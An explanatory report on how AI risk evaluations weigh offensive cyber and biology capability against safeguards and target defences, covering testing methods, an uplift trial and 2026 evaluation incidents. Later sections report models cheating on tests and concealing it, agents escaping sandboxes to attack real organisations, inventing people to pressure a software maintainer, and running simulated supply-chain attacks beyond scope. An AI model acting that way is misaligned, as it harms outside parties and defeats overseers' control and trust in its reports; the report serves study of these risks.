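# How AI risk evaluations should weigh a model's offensive capability against the defences around it

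## What is being weighed against what?

AI risk evaluations test how much harm an AI model could help someone cause. The companies that build the most capable models run them before release, as do outside researchers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Evaluators study cyberattacks and biological weapons especially closely, because a model that helped with either could contribute to harm on a very large scale.

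Evaluators run two main kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures which harmful tasks a model can do or help with, usually with its developer's safeguards switched off. A safeguard evaluation leaves them on and measures how hard a capable adversary has to work to get harmful help. The same model can look alarming in the first test and well behaved in the second, and people disagree about what to conclude when that happens. A capability score alone may overstate the risk from a well-guarded model, because few attackers may ever reach the abilities it measures, while a safeguard score alone may hide what the model could help an attacker do if the safeguards failed. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish both results. Even together, the two results leave out much of what determines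 whether anyone is harmed.

### From an aim to a harm

Suppose four criminals want to extort money from a regional hospital by locking its patient records. They have some cash and some practice with off-the-shelf hacking tools, but none of them can find a new software flaw or write the code to exploit it. They ask a commercial AI model to search the hospital's remote-access software for weaknesses, write a program that exploits one, and draft an email that a ward manager would open. If the model helps, they still have to get into the hospital's network, stay there unnoticed, reach the records and encrypt them. The hospital may then lose only a day if it has good offline backups, but it may have to cancel operations for weeks if it doesn't.

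Security professionals call the attacker's side the kill chain. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines it as the sequence of steps a threat actor must take to develop and carry out an attack. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes a wider view. It recommends that before training a model, a developer write down who might misuse it, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model matters to each task, and what the harm would be. NIST also cautions that often only some of the tasks in the chain benefit from the model at all, which is easy to forget when looking at a test score.

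The two kinds of test cover the chain like this:

| Link in the chain | Capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| An actor with an aim | Testers assume one | Testers assume one |
| Access to a model | Testers have it in full | Covers part, such as account bans |
| Help from the model | Measures how good the help can be | Measures how much effort it takes to get |
| An attack on the target | At most a simulated target | No |
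| Harm | No | No |

Both tests fall mostly in or near the middle row. NIST also wants developers to consider attackers' motives, their willingness and capacity to do harm, and how many of them there may be. It suggests using real data, case studies and expert opinion for these factors, which no test of a model can measure.

The links also affect one another. While the gang tests an exploit on its own copy of the hospital's software, the model can fail repeatedly without consequence, but on a closely monitored network, one failed attempt may raise the alarm. NIST draws this contrast when it discusses what level of performance a threat scenario requires. A success rate of, say, one in ten could therefore be enough for testing the exploit but useless on the monitored network.

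The part of the chain that neither test covers is longer in biology. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that a model can offer sophisticated laboratory guidance but cannot replace the biological materials and physical experiments an attacker needs. Misuse is only one way for a dangerous capability to do damage, and the same explainer describes a case that fits the chain badly because no malicious user started it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

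### The terms

A threat actor is the kind of attacker that evaluators assume, described by skill, money, time and aim. Here, it is four moderately skilled criminals who want a ransom. These details matter because the same model helps some attackers more than others. CSIS pictures each actor on a ladder below a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor, and the rungs are expertise, money, equipment, access and so on. A state already has most of the rungs, while a novice has few. AI adds some of the missing rungs, such as an explanation of uranium enrichment, but not others, such as the centrifuges.

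The pre-mitigation model, which developers also call "helpful-only", is the version without safeguards. It answers every request it can, so if it is asked for a program that exploits the flaw in the hospital's software, it writes the best one it can. Bowen and colleagues point out that a developer who trains a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests in the same process must make a helpful-only version specially for the test.

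The post-mitigation system is the model as users get it, with its safeguards in place. In this case, the gang types the same request into its account and gets a refusal. "System" is more accurate than "model" because much of the protection is outside the model.

Safeguards are the measures a developer puts around a model to stop misuse. One example is a classifier, a separate program that scans requests and blocks those that look like attempts to write malware. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes three types. System safeguards stop someone who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards stop threat actors from getting access at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as attackers learn. The principles don't cover theft of the model, so a good result under them doesn't rule out an attacker buying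 a stolen copy.

Target defences are the protections of the people, networks or institutions an attacker would target, such as a hospital's email filter and offline backups.

Uplift is how much more likely or cheaper a harmful attempt becomes with the model than with the tools already available. If a gang would otherwise have had to buy an exploit on the black market, and can now get one for the price of a subscription, the difference in cost is uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. NIST distinguishes three forms of uplift for cyberattacks. The model may let an attacker run more attacks with the same people, succeed more often by using better techniques, or attempt something they previously lacked the skill to do.

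Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. If a rival's model already on sale would give the gang the same help, releasing a new one adds little. Marginal risk differs from uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues define in terms of one user's ability, with conventional tools as the baseline. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines marginal risk in terms of a release and includes existing models in the baseline too. This can work in developers' favour, because if each new model is compared with the last one, every release in a series can show a small marginal risk while the series as a whole takes the gang from helpless to dangerous. A claim about marginal risk is therefore of little use unless the reader knows what its baseline includes.

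Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. In the standard technical sense, which Bengio and colleagues give, risk is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Here, the residual risk is the chance that the gang gets past the refusals and classifiers and locks the records, combined with the damage that would do. Some evaluators try to put numbers on it. Others build a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example for misuse safeguards.

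### Two different things called defences

People use the word "defences" for both safeguards and target defences, and even careful documents mix the two. NIST's introduction treats society's defences as a separate influence on misuse risk, alongside the model and the attacker. But its appendix on chemical and biological misuse lists work with DNA suppliers on screening their orders as a "safeguard approach", together with refusal training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts mitigations more clearly, into data, model, system and ecosystem levels, which at least puts a classifier and a measure in the wider world in different categories.

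A developer controls its model's safeguards and can tighten them for every user overnight, but it cannot install a patch at a hospital. Safeguards protect all possible targets, but only against people who use the model through that developer, whereas a hospital's backups protect only that hospital but work against any attacker, whatever model they use, if any. When someone publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, that protection can drop for every target on the same day, while the hospital's own defences stay the same.

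"The defences held" can describe two unrelated findings. It can mean that testers could not get the model to write malware, which is evidence about the model's safeguards but not about how well a target such as a hospital is protected. It can also mean that a helpful-only model, tested without those safeguards, wrote the malware but failed to break into a well-protected simulated network, which is evidence about the target's defences.

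### Is safety a property of the model at all?

Both tests assess danger by starting from the model. In March 2024 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that this is mostly the wrong place to start. They wrote that safety depends on the setting in which someone uses a model, so with a few exceptions one cannot ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is similar to the gang's email to the ward manager. The text of a phishing email mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment, as an ordinary email might. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model is never shown, so a model could not refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones.

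From this they argue more generally that an attacker can always ask for only the innocent-looking part of a job and withhold the context, so the model lacks the information it would need to refuse correctly. This requires no jailbreak. Training the model harder then leads it both to allow some harmful uses and to refuse some harmless requests. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be placed where attackers use the model's output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

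Later work makes the same point about models that act as well as answer. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, treats safety as a property of a model in a particular environment with a particular harness (the control software around the model). *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) divides a deployment into six parts: the model, the software that assembles its prompts, the data it can reach, its tools, how much authority it has to act, and the arrangements for human oversight and incident response. Two companies can deploy the same model and face very different risks because the other five parts differ.

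Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI law and policy, replied in May 2024 that *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argued that some protective measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. NIST's guidance offers some support for him. It separates biological and chemical capabilities with many legitimate uses from those that are "predominantly harmful", such as advice on evading the screening of DNA orders. A request of the second kind is recognisably harmful on its own, so a model can refuse it without refusing biology in general. The email example is also weaker when a model carries out the attack itself. An agent that writes the message, builds the attachment and logs in to the hospital's network has seen most of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would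 lack. Their point still holds, because an attacker can split the work between several accounts or models, but doing so takes more effort, which is what a safeguard evaluation measures.

Capability evaluations are still useful under Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They measure what a model can do with certain tools, but don't establish whether it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attackers can always misuse a model, so testers should stop trying to find out whether they can. They want the tests to provide early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. By that reasoning, if a model can break into hospital software, the response should include warning hospitals.

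The argument also changes how models should be tested. NIST advises developers to consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a downstream product. Safeguard testers need to look beyond single refusals, because a developer reviewing an account's whole history has far more evidence than a model responding to one request. Narayanan and Kapoor think such after-the-fact detection is technically much easier than judging each request alone. Who runs the tests also matters. A developer can train its model to stop giving out dangerous information, but if it builds the best possible attack around that model, it may discover a danger it can't fix, and would then have to admit that it released the model knowing about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this work, with some scrutiny of who funds them.

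## How is a model's offensive capability tested?

A capability evaluation begins with choosing a threat actor, because the same model helps some attackers more than others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Forum's member companies do this by picking a broad danger, such as cyberattacks, and working with specialists to write scenarios of how it could end in severe harm. They base the scenarios on past cases and on what they expect models to do soon.

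Testers can't attack a real hospital or grow a real pathogen to see whether a model helps, so they next need tasks that stand in for the hard parts. One common approach is what the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. Experts name the step that stops most attackers of this kind, and the testers check whether the model can get them past it. For the hospital gang, that step is writing an exploit for a new flaw. If the model can't write one either, the gang stays stuck even with full access to the model. This inference depends on the experts choosing the right bottleneck. A threat simulation avoids that weakness by running a long stretch of the scenario from end to end, but it takes more people and more time. For weaker models, developers can compare benchmark scores with those of an older model they already consider safe, which takes far less work. This method can't clear a model that outscores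 all its predecessors, which is the kind people worry about most.

The testers then switch off the safeguards or obtain a helpful-only version of the model. If a model refuses to write an exploit, they don't learn whether it could have written one. Counting the refusal as a failure would make a dangerous model look harmless, and the result would go out of date as soon as somebody published a jailbreak. Developers have agreed to let AISI disable their cyber classifiers for testing. AISI also gives models access to the open internet, since a human attacker would have it. Few users get a model with both its safeguards disabled and open internet access, and in 2026 this combination contributed to an incident in which AISI's test agents acted against real organisations.

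Removing refusals doesn't by itself bring out a model's full ability. A model that could break into a server will still score zero if it has no terminal for typing commands. Elicitation means giving the model suitable tools, clear instructions, a harness that keeps track of long tasks, enough computing time and sometimes further training. Attackers can take as long as they like to find a good set-up after a release, so testers try to find one before it.

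Developers compare the score with capability thresholds that they set in advance. The Forum's example of a threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No number of correct answers naturally corresponds to "significantly help", so someone has to decide which results on which tasks would count, and two careful teams could decide differently.

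A pass is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do it. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of computing budget, hit a broken tool or needed a better prompt. AISI notes that pass rates alone can't be used to tell whether the model would have solved more tasks with more engineering effort. Evaluators therefore treat a capability score as a lower bound on what the model can do at those tasks. The score isn't a lower bound on harm, because the tasks may be easier than real attacks.

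### Question sets and hacking puzzles

The quickest format is a set of questions that a computer can mark. For biology, the Forum lists LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers knowledge that might interest someone planning an attack. Question sets help evaluators compare models and spot early when one needs closer study. The Forum recommends phrasing each question several ways, in case the model's answers depend on the wording.

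Written questions are much worse at predicting how much a model would help a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that specialists write many of these questions in technical language, yet people often read the scores as forecasts of how useful the model would be to novices. Unlike a specialist, a novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a bad answer. Written questions also don't test whether someone can keep a dish of cells free of contamination.

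Cyber capability is easier to test, because real attackers also work on computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets tools and a target system containing a hidden string of characters, the flag, which it can reach only by exploiting a weakness. Marking is simple, since the model either produces the string or doesn't. AISI sorts its exercises by difficulty, from tasks for a technically minded non-expert up to expert level. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

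AISI also converts these results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, within a fixed computing budget. The unit is easy to grasp but rough, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and because some tasks that people do quickly are hard for models.

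Each puzzle isolates one or two skills, such as reverse engineering or attacking a website, and contains a flaw that its designer put there to be found. The gang has no guarantee that the hospital's systems contain a flaw it can find, and after finding one it would still have to carry out many other steps without losing track of what it was doing.

### "The Last Ones"

Cyber ranges test whether a model can string individual steps together into a full attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

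Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The version AISI tested in April 2026 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 3 of 10.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with one from about 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap so much that the counts alone can't establish that the newer checkpoint is better than the old one or than GPT-5.5. A second cyber range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, gives more reason to think that Mythos Preview improved. The April version couldn't complete it, while the newer one did in 3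 of 10 attempts. The April failure is hard to interpret, though, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so its ability to attack the industrial part wasn't tested.

The successes are evidence that models can now carry out long attacks on their own, under the conditions of the test. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, so the range doesn't test how an attacker gets inside, such as through the email to the ward manager. The network has no human defenders and few of the defensive tools a company might run, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Even this limited conclusion is serious, because many real organisations are small and weakly defended.

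### A trial with 153 novices

In all these tests the model works alone. To measure uplift, testers compare people who have the model with people who don't. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

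The participants worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They measured out liquids, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a laboratory virus carrying a fluorescent marker, and measured RNA. They got goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The trial's preregistered main endpoint was completing the three central tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). That difference is far too small to show whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but so few people completed the tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

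Other results lean towards some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with a model succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without one, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model makes success at a typical similar task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to considerably more than a doubling. The researchers had not planned this analysis and turned to it because completion rates were low, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. Still, the result counts against claims that mid-2025 models made the average novice many times more capable at laboratory work.

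Records of how participants used the models help explain why strong benchmark scores didn't carry over to the trial. The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. A determined attacker might learn to use a model better than participants did with four hours' training, but would also have to find the materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided.

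Participants mostly used models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. The study is good evidence about beginners using the chatbots of summer 2025, but readers can infer little from it about anyone using the models of autumn 2026.

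### How much computing is enough?

Every automated test has a budget, which evaluators usually set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The attempt ends when the tokens run out. For a long time, extra tokens hardly helped in cyber tests because models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from a mistake. But AISI, working with Irregular, a company that runs its own cyber evaluations, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, March 2026). Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

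Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a developer's threshold lay between those figures, whether the model crossed it would depend on the budget used in the test.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should therefore publish a curve in place of a single score. For any budget *t*, the curve gives the share of attempts that had succeeded by the time they had used *t* tokens. If it has gone flat by the end of the test, more tokens of the same kind would add little. If it is still rising, the final score is only a floor. They measure the slope at the end with a simple formula, where *y* is the success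 rate in percent and *cap* is the largest budget in the test:

*g* = [*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in token budget, and anything below 1 counts as flat. A model that scored 57% at half the budget and 60% at the full budget would have a slope of about 10, so its 60% would be well short of a ceiling. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it could get no further, and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off near the maximum.

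In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifts the estimated time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because the longest task AISI had reported in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, but the direction is clear. AISI's plausible explanation is that models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a tight budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have found that no model could finish it.

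More computing doesn't help on every task. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. AISI suggests that models benefit most where they can check their own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and less where feedback is weak or missing. A model giving advice about a cell culture can't see whether the cells survive. The finding that more computing helps is therefore strongest for cyber misuse, and biological scores may not climb in the same way.

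At current prices, few attackers are poor enough for a low budget to represent them realistically, although McFadyen and colleagues treat the low end of the curve as informative about people with few resources. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which the hospital gang could afford many times over. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $50, and readers can judge which attackers would pay that.

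Evaluators have to spend more, because they need many tasks and several attempts at each. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full cyber evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. At $10 a run, the evaluation costs a little over $5,000 per model. This is not much to spend before a major release, although harder tasks will need larger budgets. A cheaper test in the same study, using 20 runs limited to 1 million tokens, was enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but was poor at predicting which new tasks a new model would solve.

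### Scores that are too low, and scores that are too high

Besides budgets, refusals and faulty tools can lower a model's score. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found both among the quality problems. Turning off a classifier doesn't remove refusals the model learned in training, so testers have to read the records to tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it.

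Errors in the other direction come partly from cheating, which AISI defines as reaching the goal through a shortcut that breaks the task's rules or falls outside its scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model AISI checked in its cyber tests had tried to cheat. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the testing software to try to make it leak the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI says this suggests that training methods matter a good deal.

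Asking the models afterwards doesn't reliably reveal cheating, because they often failed to mention what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the shortcut either. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and reviews the records by hand before publishing capability results. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but can't guarantee this. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research non-profit.

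An attempt to cheat raises a model's score only if it works and nobody notices. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counted successful cases in the centre's past tests. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a solution the model reached by cheating, typically by finding a walkthrough online. On an internal test of exploiting known software flaws, the figure was at least 4.8%. In those cases, the models crashed the server with a crude overload attack instead of exploiting the flaw, and the automatic marker accepted the result. Evaluators are right to discount such a result as evidence of skill at exploitation, but the same attack could still harm a real target, such as a hospital.

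Generous marking can raise scores too. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a run and credited the best one. In runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks. Crediting the best answer is fairly realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked. It is less realistic for biology, because a novice with several pieces of advice may not know which to follow.

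These errors differ greatly in size. In the American figures, successful cheating affected at most a few percent of logs, while a larger token budget multiplied the time horizon about sevenfold. A cyber test with careful review and a tight budget is therefore more likely to understate the model's skill at the tasks than to overstate it. Raising the token budget will not show whether those tasks are easier than real attacks.

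### When models reach the top of the scale

A test saturates when the best models solve nearly everything in it. AISI's capture-the-flag suite is close to that point. It has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the low limit for its trend line partly because scores without it are too high to calculate a reliable time horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but AISI says the resulting figure understates what the models can do.

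A saturated test can still show that a model has a skill, but not how much further the skill goes or which of two strong models is more dangerous. This weakens an argument by sceptics, reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (June 2026), that people may have exaggerated the danger of Mythos. The sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. But two models that tie near the top of a test can still differ on harder tasks, and whether a launch leads to a catastrophe depends on what attackers try and which safeguards they meet, as well as on what the model can do.

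When models score near the maximum on a test, evaluators usually build a harder one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, suggests where models still have room to improve. OpenAI's model averaged 100% on Irregular's single-skill challenges in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for the older model, and had no success against fully hardened targets. AISI expects that ranges without defences will stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and is adding active monitoring and incident response to new ones.

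Comparing models with people also becomes less useful as models improve. METR (2026) notes that measuring models against human ability helps testers generalise to new tasks, but that many such benchmarks lose their value as models get very good. In biology, models already beat experts on several question sets, but the Hong trial suggests that these scores may reveal little about what a novice can do in the laboratory with a model's help. Tests that would reveal more are slow. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published six months after finishing, by which time the developers had released several newer models.

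## What are the risks of testing with the safeguards off?

A capability evaluation can reproduce an attacker's conditions by removing the model's refusals and giving it hacking tools and sometimes a live internet connection. The closer it comes to those conditions, the more harm the model can do if it attacks a real system instead of a simulated one. Testers normally guard against this by running the model's commands in an isolated environment called a sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warned in August 2025 that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely. A model that has improved at breaking into networks may well have improved at escaping a sandbox too.

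Switching off the safeguards adds to the danger. Developers build cyber classifiers to stop users like the hospital gang from getting an exploit, and the classifiers can also block an agent that starts an attack nobody asked for. A tester who disables them to measure capability loses both protections.

### Three disclosures in the summer of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations.

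*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI switched off the classifiers that protect its products but kept the network restricted. The models could fetch software packages only through an internal relay, but they found a previously unknown flaw in it and reached the internet, then Hugging Face's production systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports roughly 17,600 agent actions and four affected accounts on four outside services. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models and datasets it hosts, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*. When its investigators tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

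Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs. In each case, models had reached real organisations' systems from a test environment that another company had supplied. The prompt described this environment as an offline simulation, but it had a live internet connection. One model solved its puzzle by publishing a malicious package in a public software registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this rate is a poor guide to how often a model with an open connection would reach real systems, because most of the runs may have had no route to the internet.

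OpenAI had a similar case in a test with Irregular. A made-up target name matched a real web address, and the model attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise. SC Media reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario. One mistake by a testing company can evidently affect several developers.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed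 unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These counts aren't reliable rates, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

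AISI gives several causes. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the permitted scope, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. The prompt listed several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but gave the agents no rules for using the internet. AISI had thought such rules might be unnecessary for models with alignment training. It also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. It can't yet say when, or whether, the agent understood that its targets were real.

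AISI, a government body with no model to sell, describes its own failures in its account. This is hard to reconcile with the suspicion among some commentators, reported by Out-Law, that the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products.

### What a model does unasked

Nobody running these tests had asked for an attack on an outsider. Neither a capability score nor a score for misuse safeguards measures propensity, which is what a model tends to do unasked, because both tests are designed for cases where a person wants the harm. Suppose the hospital hires a security firm, and the firm asks an agent to check the remote-access software. If the agent gets stuck and breaks into the software manufacturer's systems to look for a way round, the harm happens without a gang, a jailbreak or a malicious request. OpenAI now treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model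 as separate routes to harm, and says its protections for GPT-6 Astra must cover both.

Before Astra's public release, AISI measured its propensity to carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this time AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt without them.

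The accompanying paper, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), describes how the testers prepared starting situations and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. Some situations began with a summary of earlier work, like those a long-running agent receives when its full record no longer fits in its memory. Such summaries had played a part in the July incident, and they let the testers start the model partway through a long job without running all of it.

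According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still did so occasionally when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

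The 29.2% is not the chance that a customer's copy of Astra will attack someone, because AISI drew on past incidents to design the test and the model running each simulation could rewind it and try another approach. AISI also thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently, which could have raised or lowered the figure. The comparison with the older models is more informative than the figure, though it could also mislead if some models recognise simulations more readily than others.

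OpenAI, by contrast, reports from its own tests that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results as 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, and 0.0% for Astra. Both sets of findings could be right, because the models faced different situations and training can remove one known failure while leaving related ones. Six days after publishing OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised it to clarify how this test relates to Astra's training, and cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A propensity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what situation produced it.

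Even a low propensity to stray outside set limits matters when testers run a model many times. An evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks has 535 runs. If one run in a thousand strayed, and the runs were independent, there would be about a 41% chance of at least one straying. At one in a hundred, the chance would be over 99%. Better capability tests may make this worse, because evaluators need harder tasks as models improve, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules.

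### AISI's new test environment

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work after making three changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes as a first phase.

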